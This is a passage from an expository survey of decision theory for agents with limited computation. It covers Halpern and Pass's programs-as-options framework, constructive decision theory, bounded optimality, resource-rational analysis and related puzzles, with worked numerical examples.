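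With many statements, finding the nearest coherent credences can take too long, because the agent must work out which combinations of statements can be true together. If inaccuracy is measured by squared error, the agent can still become more accurate by repairing only the connections it knows about. Suppose it knows that "rain" and "no rain" are opposites and ignores every other connection. All coherent credences respect this connection, and so do the truth values themselves. Moving to the nearest credences that respect it therefore brings the agent closer to the truth in every possible situation, for much the same geometric reason as before.

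This does not help with connections that the agent has not noticed. A logic student who has credence 0.5 in a logical truth, without recognizing it as one, can't tell whether to raise or lower that credence. Staffel suggests that the student's evidence supports a credence of 1, although a student who merely guessed would not hold that credence rationally. A credence of 0.5 would be rationally held, but the evidence does not support it.

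Jackson objects that this standard assumes that everyone's evidence fully supports every logical truth, including those a person couldn't work out even with unlimited time. Someone who has a proof can still use the standard to score the student's credence, but the student can't use it to choose a credence.

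## Decision theories in which the options are programs

A student who can't tell whether a statement is a logical truth can still decide whether to spend an hour looking for a proof. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), the computer scientists Halpern and Pass make expected utility theory account for the effort of thinking, which Savage feared would lead to a paradox. Their agent chooses a program, which then determines the act. The agent's utility depends on both the act and how much computing the program does.

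Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, also make programs the options, but for a different reason. Their programs are written instructions, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, else buy Google". They start from preferences between these instructions and construct the probabilities and utilities, as well as the states and outcomes that Savage's theorem takes as given.

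### Charging for computation

A computational decision problem, as Halpern and Pass define it, has eight components:

- S, the possible states of the world
- T, the possible inputs to the program
- A, the available acts
- Pr, a probability function over pairs of a state and an input
- 𝓜, the programs (Turing machines) that the agent can choose from
- C, a complexity function, where C(M, s, t) is the cost of running program M on input t in state s
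- O, an output function, where O(M, s, t) is the act that M outputs on input t in state s
- u, a utility function that depends on the state, the input, the act and the complexity

The agent chooses the program with the highest expected utility, adding up over all states s and inputs t:

EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

Complexity can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program, or the difficulty of coming up with it.

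The states of the world represent what the agent believes about its programs, so a program's output and running time can depend on the state even though both are mathematical facts. If the agent thinks a program has a 2/3 chance of finishing on time, then the states in which the program does so have a total probability of 2/3. Some states are mathematically impossible, like those in which 181 × 457 is 82,719.

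### Is the number prime?

In an example from Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008), someone sees a long number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A right answer earns $10, a wrong answer loses $10, and passing earns $1. If computing doesn't lower the person's utility, the only rational choice is to give the right answer, however long the number is.

Suppose the agent has a program that gives the right answer with probability p and costs nothing to run. Its expected payoff in dollars is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which is more than the $1 for passing only if p is above 0.55. If running the program costs c dollars, p must be above (11 + c)/20, so a cost of $2 raises the required accuracy from 55% to 65%. If the cost is $9 or more, even a program that is never wrong is no better than passing.

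In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) consider a problem in which a right answer earns $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. Even a program that costs nothing to run must be right more than 99.9% of the time to do better than passing. No program is worth running if it costs more than $1, because a right answer earns only $1 more than passing.

The best program also depends on which numbers the agent expects to see. About 4% of the whole numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime, so if the number is drawn at random from this range, a program that always answers "not prime" earns about $9.25 on average under the first set of payoffs. A perfect test is then worth running only if it costs less than about 75 cents. But if primes and non-primes are equally likely, the same program earns nothing on average, and an agent without a decent test should pass.

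The best program also depends on whether the agent chooses before or after it sees the number. For any particular number, the best program is either one that just outputs "prime" or one that just outputs "not prime". An agent that was certain of all mathematical truths would pick the right one and never compute anything. A decision theory can avoid this by having the agent choose before it sees the number, or by using the states to represent the agent's uncertainty about which numbers are prime.

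### When to stop reading

Halpern and Pass use their theory to explain several habits that psychologists regard as biases, such as giving too much weight to first impressions. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. It can read signals that each match the digit with some probability above 1/2. A correct guess adds 1 to its utility, and reading a signal subtracts c. The more signals the agent has read, the less it can expect another one to improve its guess. At some point, the expected gain from reading more is smaller than the utility lost, and the agent does best to ignore all later evidence.

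For example, suppose that each signal is right 70% of the time and costs 0.02. An agent that decides in advance how many signals to read, and then goes with the majority, gets these results:

| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.734 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.721 |

Five signals are best. An agent that can stop at any time does better by reading until one answer is three signals ahead, which gives an expected utility of about 0.80.

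Two agents that follow this last rule can reach opposite conclusions when given the same sequence of signals. Suppose one starts as if it had already seen one signal for 0, and the other as if it had already seen one for 1. The signals are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. After two signals, the first agent is three ahead for 0 and stops. The second reads all six and ends up three ahead for 1.

A similar explanation covers people's tendency to stick with what they have. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, new professors chose them more often than those who already had a plan did. Someone who is fairly happy with a plan may reasonably decide that studying the alternatives isn't worth the time.

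All these agents maximize expected utility. They look biased only to an observer who leaves out the cost of reading and thinking.

### What half a combination is worth

In standard decision theory, the value of a piece of information is the expected utility of deciding after learning it, minus the expected utility of deciding now. Halpern and Pass describe a case in which this definition seems to give the wrong answer. A safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning it is worth $1,000,000. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits. How much should the agent pay for the first 20 digits?

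By the usual calculation, the digits are worth nothing, because they don't make any secret number more or less likely. But they reduce the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. If the agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, its chance of opening the safe without the digits is 2⁻²⁰, so its expected gain is about 95 cents. With the digits, it is sure to open the safe, so they are worth almost $1,000,000.

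The general formula compares the best program the agent could choose after learning something with the best one it could choose now:

value = E[max over M of EU(M, given what the agent learns)] − max over M of EU(M)

The same approach applies to conversations. Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100. Without help, its expected payoff is 1. If it may ask seven yes-or-no questions, it can find the number by halving the range each time, so the conversation is worth 99. Now suppose the informant reveals the number only if the agent first factors the product of two large primes. This conversation is also worth 99 if computation doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, but it may be worth nothing if it does.

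### Limiting memory instead

A decision theory can also limit an agent's computation instead of penalizing the agent for it. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) does this by modelling the agent as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory.

The economist Andrea Wilson studied an agent that receives signals about an unchanging fact and must eventually make one decision. The best automaton with few internal states responds only to the two most informative kinds of signal. Its states form a line, and the states at the two ends are hard to leave. An automaton that reaches one end early tends to stay there even if later evidence points the other way. Limited memory can therefore give early signals a lasting influence, even if reading signals takes no effort.

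Halpern and colleagues model a world that is either good or bad in each round and occasionally switches. A safe act yields 0, while a risky act yields 1 if the world is good and −1 if it is bad. Only the risky act produces a signal. In state 0, their automaton chooses the safe act but occasionally moves to state 1 to explore. In every other state it chooses the risky act, moving up one state after a strong good signal and down one after a strong bad signal.

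An agent that always knew whether the world was good would average 0.5 per round, and one that always took the risk would average 0. In a simulation with a 0.1% chance of a switch in each round, an automaton with five states averaged more than 0.4, and one with two states more than 0.15. Halpern and colleagues also prove that the automaton's payoff approaches the ideal as its number of states grows, provided the world changes rarely enough. The automaton uses its current state as a rough tally of recent signals and never calculates a probability.

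The two approaches overlap, because a suitable charge for internal states will lead an agent to choose an automaton of any given size.

### Games without an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by being the only one to change. Every game with finitely many players and moves has one if players can randomize without losing utility. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass show that such a game may have none if randomizing itself reduces a player's utility.

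In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and in the only equilibrium both players make each move with probability 1/3. Suppose we subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move, and 2 for using one that randomizes. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well on average as randomizing, and the deduction is 1 smaller, so neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them isn't winning and would gain by switching to the move that beats the other's, so the game with these deductions has no equilibrium.

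There may be no equilibrium even without a separate penalty for randomizing. Suppose only steps after a program's first 10,000 are penalized. A program that tosses a fair coin a limited number of times can only produce probabilities whose denominators are powers of 2, such as 1/4 or 3/8, so it can't make each move with probability exactly 1/3. But it can come extremely close, so the players can choose strategies where neither could gain more than a tiny amount by switching.

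Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomizing over programs does not itself reduce a player's utility, there are finitely many programs and inputs, and the game's probabilities and utilities are computable. They first treat each program as a single move in an ordinary game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. They then show that some equilibrium has computable probabilities, so a program can do the randomizing. An equilibrium also exists under similar conditions if no computation reduces a player's utility.

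Players who avoid randomizing because it takes extra computation don't violate the independence axiom. The axiom concerns lotteries whose odds are part of the option. A program that tosses its own coins is a separate option, and the computation it uses counts against it, so it can be worse than every move it chooses between.

Another obstacle arises when more computing always helps. Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2015), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, describe a game in which two players, both limited to polynomial-time programs, compete to solve more puzzles from a series of increasing difficulty. If some functions are easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse, the game has no equilibrium, because a player can always solve more puzzles by running for longer. Even a single agent may have no best program. Someone trying to break a code,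 for example, can always improve the odds slightly by making more guesses. Maximizing expected utility then selects no program, unless one ignores negligible gains or subtracts some utility for each guess.

### Can costs explain anything?

Costs can also explain why people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when they play it for a known number of rounds. In Halpern and Pass's version, each player gets 3 in a round if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Standard theory predicts that both will defect in every round, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

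Suppose instead that both play "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. The best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but this requires counting the rounds. If future payoffs are multiplied by δ each round, defecting in the last round, N, gains 2δᴺ. Tit for tat is therefore an equilibrium if the memory needed for counting reduces a player's payoff by at least that much, δ is above 0.5, and there are at least three rounds. With δ = 0.9 and 50 rounds, a reduction of 0.011 is enough.

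The weakness of such explanations is that a suitable cost can explain almost any behaviour. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that for any strategies programs can carry out, some choice of costs makes those strategies the best ones. They reply that people do keep to strategies they know are not the best because switching takes effort. This is true, but a cost explains a choice only if there is evidence for the cost besides the choice itself. For the prisoner's dilemma, Halpern and Pass suggest getting such evidence by showing players a counter with the number of rounds left. If the players then behave differently, remembering the round was probably a burden.

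### Instructions and the cancellation axiom

Halpern and Pass take the states and their probabilities as given. Blume and colleagues object that real choices don't come with a list of states. An investor thinks about instructions such as "buy 100 shares of IBM" and comes up with states by asking in what circumstances one instruction would turn out better than another.

Their language starts from primitive tests, which are yes-or-no questions such as whether the economy will be strong next year, and primitive choices, such as buying certain shares. One can combine tests using "and" and "not". If t is a test and a and b are choices, then "if t then a else b" is also a choice. Both a and b may themselves contain tests. An atom is a complete set of answers to the primitive tests, so two primitive tests give four atoms. In each atom, every program leads to exactly one primitive choice.

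The theory's main axiom is cancellation. It applies to two lists of programs, a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ, that lead to the same primitive choices, each equally often, in every atom. If aᵢ is at least as good as bᵢ for every i below n, then bₙ must be at least as good as aₙ. The idea is that the two lists are equally good overall, so if the first is at least as good in every other pair, it can't be better in the last.

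The Allais lotteries show how the axiom works. Let the tests ask which ticket the organizer draws, and let the primitive choices be sums of money. One list contains L2 and L3, and the other contains L1 and L4:

| List | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, L3 | $2,400, $0 | $2,400, $2,500 | $2,400, $0 |
| L1, L4 | $0, $2,400 | $2,500, $2,400 | $2,400, $0 |

In each column, the two lists contain the same amounts. An agent that considers L2 at least as good as L1 must therefore consider L4 at least as good as L3, which rules out the common pattern of preferring L2 to L1 and L3 to L4.

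Cancellation implies transitivity and a form of independence, but is stronger than both together. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two medals an agent gets. The agent prefers gold on heads and silver on tails to the reverse, and silver on heads and bronze on tails to the reverse. Both preferences suggest it thinks heads is more likely. But it also prefers bronze on heads and gold on tails to the reverse, which suggests it thinks tails is more likely. Blume and colleagues show that preferences with this pattern can satisfy transitivity and their form of independence but violate cancellation.

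### Constructing the states

Suppose an agent has complete preferences over a finite set of programs. Blume and colleagues prove that these preferences satisfy cancellation if and only if there are states, outcomes, a probability function p, a utility function u, and a way of reading each program as a function from states to outcomes, such that

a ≼ b if and only if Σ p(s)u(a(s)) ≤ Σ p(s)u(b(s))

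where the sums run over all states s. The atoms can serve as the states.

If the preferences are incomplete, a somewhat stronger version of cancellation gives a set of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a utility function. The agent considers one program at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every pair, as with the collector's two utility functions. The pairs can always be chosen so that they all share one utility function, or instead so that they all share one probability function.

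With a single utility function, each state can pair an atom with one way of completing the agent's preferences. One can then describe the agent as uncertain about its own preferences as well as about the world. If it fills a gap in its preferences, it updates as if it had learned a fact, by ruling out the states whose rankings disagree with the new preference.

The agent has to compare far fewer options than in Savage's theory, but its preferences also determine its beliefs less precisely. Suppose there is a single test t, and the agent prefers a to b, and "if t then a else b" to "if t then b else a". Any probability of t above 1/2 fits these preferences, whether 0.51 or 0.99. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function only because the agent ranks infinitely many acts.

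The freedom to choose the outcomes causes a further problem. The proof first constructs a utility function that may value the same primitive choice *a* differently in different states. It then treats "*a* in state *s*" as a separate outcome, so that each outcome has a single utility. Blume and colleagues accept that dividing the result into beliefs and desires makes sense only if there is an independent reason to choose those outcomes. For decisions with obvious outcomes, such as the payouts of an insurance policy, they prove another theorem that takes the outcomes as fixed. This theorem requires several more axioms and a language in which programs can randomize.

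### Same facts, different words

Because the agent ranks descriptions, the theory can represent agents whose choices depend on wording. In a 1982 experiment, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 surgery patients, 90 survive the period after the operation, 68 are alive after one year, and 34 after five. They also read that of 100 radiation patients, all survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year, and 22 after five. In this group, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% in a group that read the same outcomes as numbers of deaths.

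If options are functions from states to outcomes, the two groups faced the same choice. In the theory of Blume and colleagues, "34 of 100 are alive" and "66 of 100 are dead" can be separate tests. The agent also has a theory of the world, which is a set of tests it is certain are true. If that set includes the equivalence of the two statements, cancellation requires the agent to treat them alike. If not, some atoms make one statement true and the other false, and the agent can satisfy cancellation even if its choice changes with the wording.

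This version still assumes that the agent recognizes every logical equivalence between tests. For example, it must recognize that "(t₁ and t₂) or t₃" is equivalent to "not ((not-t₁ and not-t₃) or (not-t₂ and not-t₃))". Blume and colleagues drop this assumption by fixing a finite list of tests and replacing the atoms with every way of marking the tests true or false, including logically inconsistent ways. The representation theorems still hold.

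Blume and colleagues show that agents who fail to see that two descriptions are equivalent can still have an expected utility representation, but they take no position on whether such failures are irrational. As a norm, however, cancellation has the same weakness as Hacking's proposal, because ignorance makes it easier to satisfy. A patient who sees no connection between survival and death rates can satisfy cancellation while choosing differently each time the doctor rewords the figures.

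### Describing what an act brings about

Blume and colleagues use language to describe when an agent acts, but leave the acts themselves unanalysed. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) describes the acts in the same language. The act do(φ) makes the statement φ true. For example, a policy-maker might compare do(the minimum wage is $15) with doing nothing.

Such a description leaves most of the consequences open, such as whether businesses close or replace workers with machines. Bjorndahl and Halpern therefore add a selection function, which assigns to each state the "closest" state in which φ is true. Which state is closest depends on the agent's view of the world, so two people can agree that the policy leads to a $15 minimum wage but disagree about all its other consequences. Given suitable axioms, preferences between such acts yield a selection function as well as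 probabilities and utilities.

*Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the approach to plans with several steps, such as walking to a café and then calling a friend if it is open. Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that if an agent's preferences over these plans are complete and transitive and satisfy a version of cancellation, one can represent the agent as maximizing expected utility. This version of cancellation requires indifference between acts whose descriptions are logically equivalent. They concede that cancellation is "not particularly intuitive" and are trying to break it down into simpler axioms.

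Their proof assigns the same probability to every possible starting state, whatever the agent's preferences, so only the utility function reflects those preferences. The probabilities in this representation are therefore not evidence of what the agent believes.

### What each theory leaves out

In Halpern and Pass's theory, the computation used to run a program counts against the agent's utility, but the computation used to choose the program does not. The agent must have coherent credences about how long each program will run and how often it will be right, and must find the program with the highest expected utility, without any of this work being counted. An agent that can't factor 82,717 in ten seconds must still have credences about all the factoring programs available to it. The theory avoids the paradox that Savage feared by not counting the work of choosing. Counting it would raise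 the question of how to choose a way of choosing.

Assuming that an agent chooses its program optimally can still be more realistic than assuming that it solves every problem optimally. A designer who has ten programs and thousands of similar problems can measure how fast and accurate each program is, which may be much easier than solving every problem exactly. The assumption is less plausible if the problem is new or the set of programs is huge. Halpern and Pass suggest that an agent could start with a few programs it understands, including one for "thinking", which finds more programs or improves the agent's estimates. A chess player looks for promising moves in a similar way. But they acknowledge that once the effort of calculating probabilities and utilities is counted too, it is no longer clear what an optimal decision is.

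Blume and colleagues don't account for the computation an agent uses, and satisfying their axiom can take a great deal of it. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and considers every atom possible. Then for any test φ, the agent should prefer "if φ then a else b" to b unless φ is contradictory, in which case it should be indifferent. An agent that always got this right could tell whether any combination of tests is contradictory, which is an NP-hard problem. Allowing logically inconsistent states removes this requirement, but only because the agent no longer has to notice contradictions.

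Blume and colleagues suggest that one could also exclude programs whose tests are too costly to run. This limits the agent's options without weighing a test's cost against its benefit. In the example with the $10 prize, Halpern and Pass's agent can decide that a perfect test for primes is worth running at $2 but not at $9.50. In Blume and colleagues' theory, the test is either free or unavailable.

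## Bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis

Halpern and Pass's agent chooses its own program, and their theory doesn't count the work of choosing it. If a designer or a process such as evolution chooses the program instead, the agent only has to run it. One can then judge the program by how well it does on a given machine in a given environment, rather than by whether each of its choices is the best available.

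### From good choices to good procedures

The economist Herbert Simon started this line of thought in the 1950s. In 1955 he called for a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacities that organisms actually have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His best-known proposal is satisficing, which means setting an aspiration level, looking at options one at a time, and taking the first that meets it. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) gives the example of a conference visitor who wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles, with three stars and breakfast, and books the first such room on the list. In 1976 Simon called behaviour procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation".

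This leaves open which deliberation is appropriate. The statistician I. J. Good proposed an answer in 1971, which he called "type II" rationality: maximize expected utility, taking the costs of deliberation into account. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, found a difficulty. For every move, a type II chess player would pick the sequence of calculations that leads to the best move within the time limit. But finding that sequence also takes computation, and is often harder than the original problem. They concluded that designers should look for the best program, because the program produces all the agent's deliberations and is what a designer controls.

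### The best program for a machine

Let M be a machine and L the set of programs it can run. The designer has a set **E** of possible environments, each with a probability p(E), and a utility function over everything that might happen in them. V(l, M, E) is the utility of what happens when M runs program l in environment E. The value of the program is its average over the environments, and a bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest value:

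V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

l_opt = argmax over l in L of V(l, M, **E**)

Computation time needs no separate penalty term, because the environment keeps changing while the machine computes. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find perfect moves but lose on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs. At least one of them has the best expected score under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which.

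They did find the best programs for some very simple machines. One machine has three procedures for recommending an act. The first takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. The machine must act when an alarm sounds, which is equally likely at any time in the next 10 seconds. It then follows the best recommendation it has, and scores 0 if it has none.

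| Program | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| 2-second procedure | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

No program does better than 0.25, so the machine gains nothing by using its most accurate procedure. If the alarm always sounded after 8 seconds, that procedure would be the best choice. In a more realistic model, where a machine reads postcodes and sorts letters, running several neural networks in turn did about 7% better at six letters a minute than the best single network on the same hardware.

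### Allowing for faster hardware

The best program in this strict sense is hard to identify for anything complicated, and a slightly different machine may need a different one. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser property, modelled on the way computer scientists ignore constant factors in running times. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l obtains in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

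V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

Here kM is a version of M that runs k times faster. The program may perform worse than a rival program on equal hardware, but with a fixed speed-up, the same for all large problems, it performs at least as well.

With this much slack, a single universal program can handle many deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. In the alarm example, on a machine four times as fast, it completes the 7-second procedure after 2.75 seconds and has an expected quality of about 0.55. The best program for the faster machine would reach 0.58, so most of the improvement over 0.25 comes from the hardware. But the universal program gets close to 0.58 without any information about when the alarm is likely to sound.

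### When to stop thinking

A program can also decide while it runs whether to go on computing. This is called metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the choice, minus the cost of the time it takes:

value of computing = E[utility of the best act afterwards] − utility of the best act now − cost of time

A route planner for a delivery van might have three options. The main road takes 30 minutes. The tunnel takes either 22 or 42 minutes, and the river road either 24 or 40, with both times equally likely on each route. The planner can work out the actual time for the tunnel or the river road, but each calculation takes 1.5 minutes, during which the van waits.

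Checking the tunnel saves 8 minutes half the time, so the expected saving is 4 minutes and the check's net value is 2.5. For the river road, the expected saving is 3 minutes and the net value is 1.5. The planner therefore checks the tunnel first. If the tunnel takes 22 minutes, the river road can't be faster, so the planner should stop. If the tunnel takes 42 minutes, checking the river road still has a net value of 1.5 minutes, so the planner should check it too. This policy takes 26.75 minutes on average, including waiting, compared with 27.5 for always checking both routes and 30 for checking neither.

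Calculating these values also takes time, so practical systems estimate them, often by considering one computation at a time. This can go badly wrong. The agent described earlier, which guesses a hidden digit from costly signals, does well to keep reading until one answer is three signals ahead. But when one answer is only one signal ahead, the next signal can at most produce a tie, so it cannot improve the guess and seems not worth reading. An agent that values signals one at a time therefore stops too early. Russell and Subramanian say there is no reason to suppose that such approximations are optimal.

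### Explaining human biases

Psychologists have turned bounded optimality into a method for studying people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a brain B as

h* = argmax over h in H of (E[u(result)] − E[cost])

where H is the set of heuristics that B can carry out, and the cost covers the time and mental resources that the heuristic uses up. The researcher describes what a mental ability is for, assumes a set of basic operations and their costs, derives the best algorithm, and tests its predictions on people. If they fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

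Such an optimization can produce anchoring, the tendency to give estimates too close to a number one has just seen. Suppose someone starts 16 units from the right answer, and each adjustment halves the remaining error but takes effort that is as undesirable as 1.5 units of error. The first three adjustments remove 8, 4 and 2 units, but a fourth would remove only 1, so it is best to stop after three, with an estimate 2 units too close to the starting number. The bias should shrink if errors matter more and grow if time becomes more valuable.

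The method can also show that people fall short of resource-rationality. In one kind of experiment that Lieder and Griffiths review, participants repeatedly judge whether more dots are moving left or right, working at their own pace to earn as many points per second as possible. The best policy is to add up the evidence until one answer is ahead by a certain margin. People waited for a larger margin than was optimal, although research on decision-making has often concluded that people think too little. Doctoral work that Lieder (2020) later summarized used a program to derive the best heuristics for choosing among several gambles. The program found a previously undescribed heuristic that people seem to use often. On average, people's decisions were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

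The figure depends on the costs the researcher assumes. Halpern and Pass faced the objection that one can explain almost any behaviour by choosing a suitable cost. The same objection applies here, because the method lets researchers revise the costs after seeing the data. Independent measurements of how long mental operations take would best guard against this.

Accounts of resource rationality differ on whether it is a normative standard or a tool for building models. Lieder's summary presents it as a normative standard for people. Lieder and Griffiths call it a "methodological device" for building models, and deny that they designed it as a new standard for assessing judgments. Icard, in *Resource Rationality*, gives it both roles. *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths 2026), the most recent full treatment, starts from the conflict between expected utility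 maximization and what people do, and offers a framework for deriving new models of human cognition. Resource rationality could be the right standard for a machine even if people are poor approximations of resource-rational agents.

### Choosing how to choose

Counting the work of choosing a program may lead to a regress. If the agent can't be expected to choose the best act, there is little reason to expect it to choose the best procedure for choosing acts, or the best procedure for choosing among those procedures.

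Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives a formal answer. An agent can take either $100 or a sum that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent could also try to find out whether the number is prime, and might first buy a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language. D₀ is the set of acts, and D₁ adds every procedure for reducing the agent's uncertainty about those acts. The agent may also be uncertain about the procedures, for example about how long they take, so D₂ adds the ways to reduce that uncertainty, and so on.

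Lipman looks for a set that contains every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the set's own members. The finite levels are generally not enough, because a procedure that investigates something new at level 1, then at level 2, and so on without end belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the sequence beyond the finite levels, and proves that it eventually stops growing if there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can investigate in a single computation. The resulting set contains all the agent's options, including every way of thinking about them, and the agent chooses the one it perceives as best.

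This shows that modelling a bounded agent as using the best procedure is consistent, but it doesn't show how the agent could find that procedure. The modeller constructs the list, and the agent may be badly mistaken about what is best. Thorstad adds that with every level the problem looks less like one that a bounded agent faces. Mongin goes further in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* and discusses the regress as part of a case for doubting that optimizing makes an agent rational.

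The other answer is that the agent doesn't have to do the optimizing. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, development and learning have already found good heuristics for most of the decisions people face. *The roots of rationality* lists six processes that can produce well-adapted behaviour: thinking, learning, development, market selection, cultural evolution and genetic evolution. Russell and Subramanian prove that, in their simple setting, a machine can learn a program close to the best one from examples. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of a procedure's quality is within η of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best program by at most ε + 2η.

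This answer stops the regress, and it can also save computing time overall. If a designer uses 1,000 hours of computing on a program that saves one second in each of ten million decisions, the program saves about 2,800 hours. But designers and learning processes also have limited resources, so the program they arrive at may not be the best. Lieder and Griffiths likewise expect people's heuristics to be only roughly resource-rational.

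### Schwarz's puzzle

In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz argues that an agent choosing for itself should apparently never calculate them. Suppose that, by the agent's own credences, going left has expected utility 10 and going right has 8, and that calculating lowers utility by 1. If the agent thinks the calculation is equally likely to favour either side, calculating has expected utility 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 7 = 8. If the agent is certain that it will favour left, calculating has expected utility 9. Both are lower than the 10 from going left straight away. In general, the expected utility of calculating and then acting is an average of the direct options' expected utilities, minus the utility lost by calculating, so it can't exceed that of the best direct option.

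The proof assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of the state of the world. That seems fair, because the result depends only on the agent's own credences and utilities.

The first reply Schwarz considers is to compare calculating only with other ways of deciding, such as trusting one's instincts. But someone at a fork in the road seems able to just go left, without first choosing a way to decide. The second reply is that an agent that satisfies the probability axioms and knows its own credences and utilities already knows how the calculation will turn out. An agent that doesn't know is incoherent, so it is unclear why it should maximize expected utility. Schwarz concludes that we need a good model of bounded agents before we can say when they should calculate.

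Bounded optimality avoids the puzzle by comparing programs at the design stage, when the designer doesn't know which forks the agent will meet. If left is worth 10 and right 0 at half of the forks, and the values are reversed at the rest, a program that always goes left averages 5, while one that calculates averages 9. The independence assumption now fails, because the calculation has different results at different forks. A program that took the better road without calculating would average 10, but the machine may be unable to run one. At a fork, the agent calculates because it is programmed to, without first having to compare calculating with going left.

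### Good programs that break the axioms

The best program can still produce bad choices. In Thorstad's example, a hotel guest may pass over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then book a barely acceptable one for $149. On Simon's definition, the booking is rational because the search method was rational. Thorstad objects that the guest would probably change the booking on seeing the two rooms side by side, and he proposes judging acts and procedures separately. On this view, the guest booked the wrong room even though the search method was right. This seems the better description, because we can then use the axioms of preference to criticize the booking without also criticizing the search method.

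Satisficing can break transitivity. Suppose rooms A, B and C are all acceptable, and a website that offers them in pairs lists A before B, B before C, and C before A. A guest who takes the first acceptable room chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. A designer might still prefer a program that chooses this way to one that compares every room, if comparing takes long enough.

A bounded-optimal program may also randomize when an expected utility maximizer would have no reason to. The expected utility of a random choice between two acts is an average of their expected utilities, so it can't exceed the better of the two. *Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) shows that this argument fails for agents with limited memory. For example, a driver will pass 35 empty intersections with stop signs. At each, there is a 10% chance that a patrol officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping K times costs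 1.1 to the power K in wear on the car. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip 3 signs, at an expected cost of about 27.1, but a driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow it. For that driver, always stopping costs 28.1, while skipping each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of about 27.4.

The benefit of randomizing can be much larger. In another of Icard's examples, an agent has to work out whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time, and its memory can hold only its current guess. The best program without randomness guesses 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. After 200 tosses it is right 57% of the time. A program that switches back to 99% after heads with a probability of about 3% is right at least 77% of the time.

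At any single stop sign, the driver seems to violate independence by preferring a gamble between stopping and skipping to either act. There is no violation when the options are whole programs, because a program that tosses its own coins is a separate option, as in Halpern and Pass's games. Tossing a coin once to choose between "always stop" and "always skip" would not help.

### The designer's standard

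The definition of bounded optimality thus applies expected utility to the designer's choice of program rather than to the agent's own choices. The ranking of programs by V is complete and transitive, and it also satisfies continuity and independence if the designer values a lottery over programs at the probability-weighted average of their values. The utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. A designer who accepts every axiom may therefore have good reason to build an agent that violates some of them.

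Some program always meets this standard, so applying it to programs is consistent with "ought implies can". That principle is still an objection to requiring the designer to find the best program, because the search may take more computation than any designer has. The designer also has to specify how probable each environment is, and a program that is best when letters arrive every ten seconds may do badly when they arrive every two.

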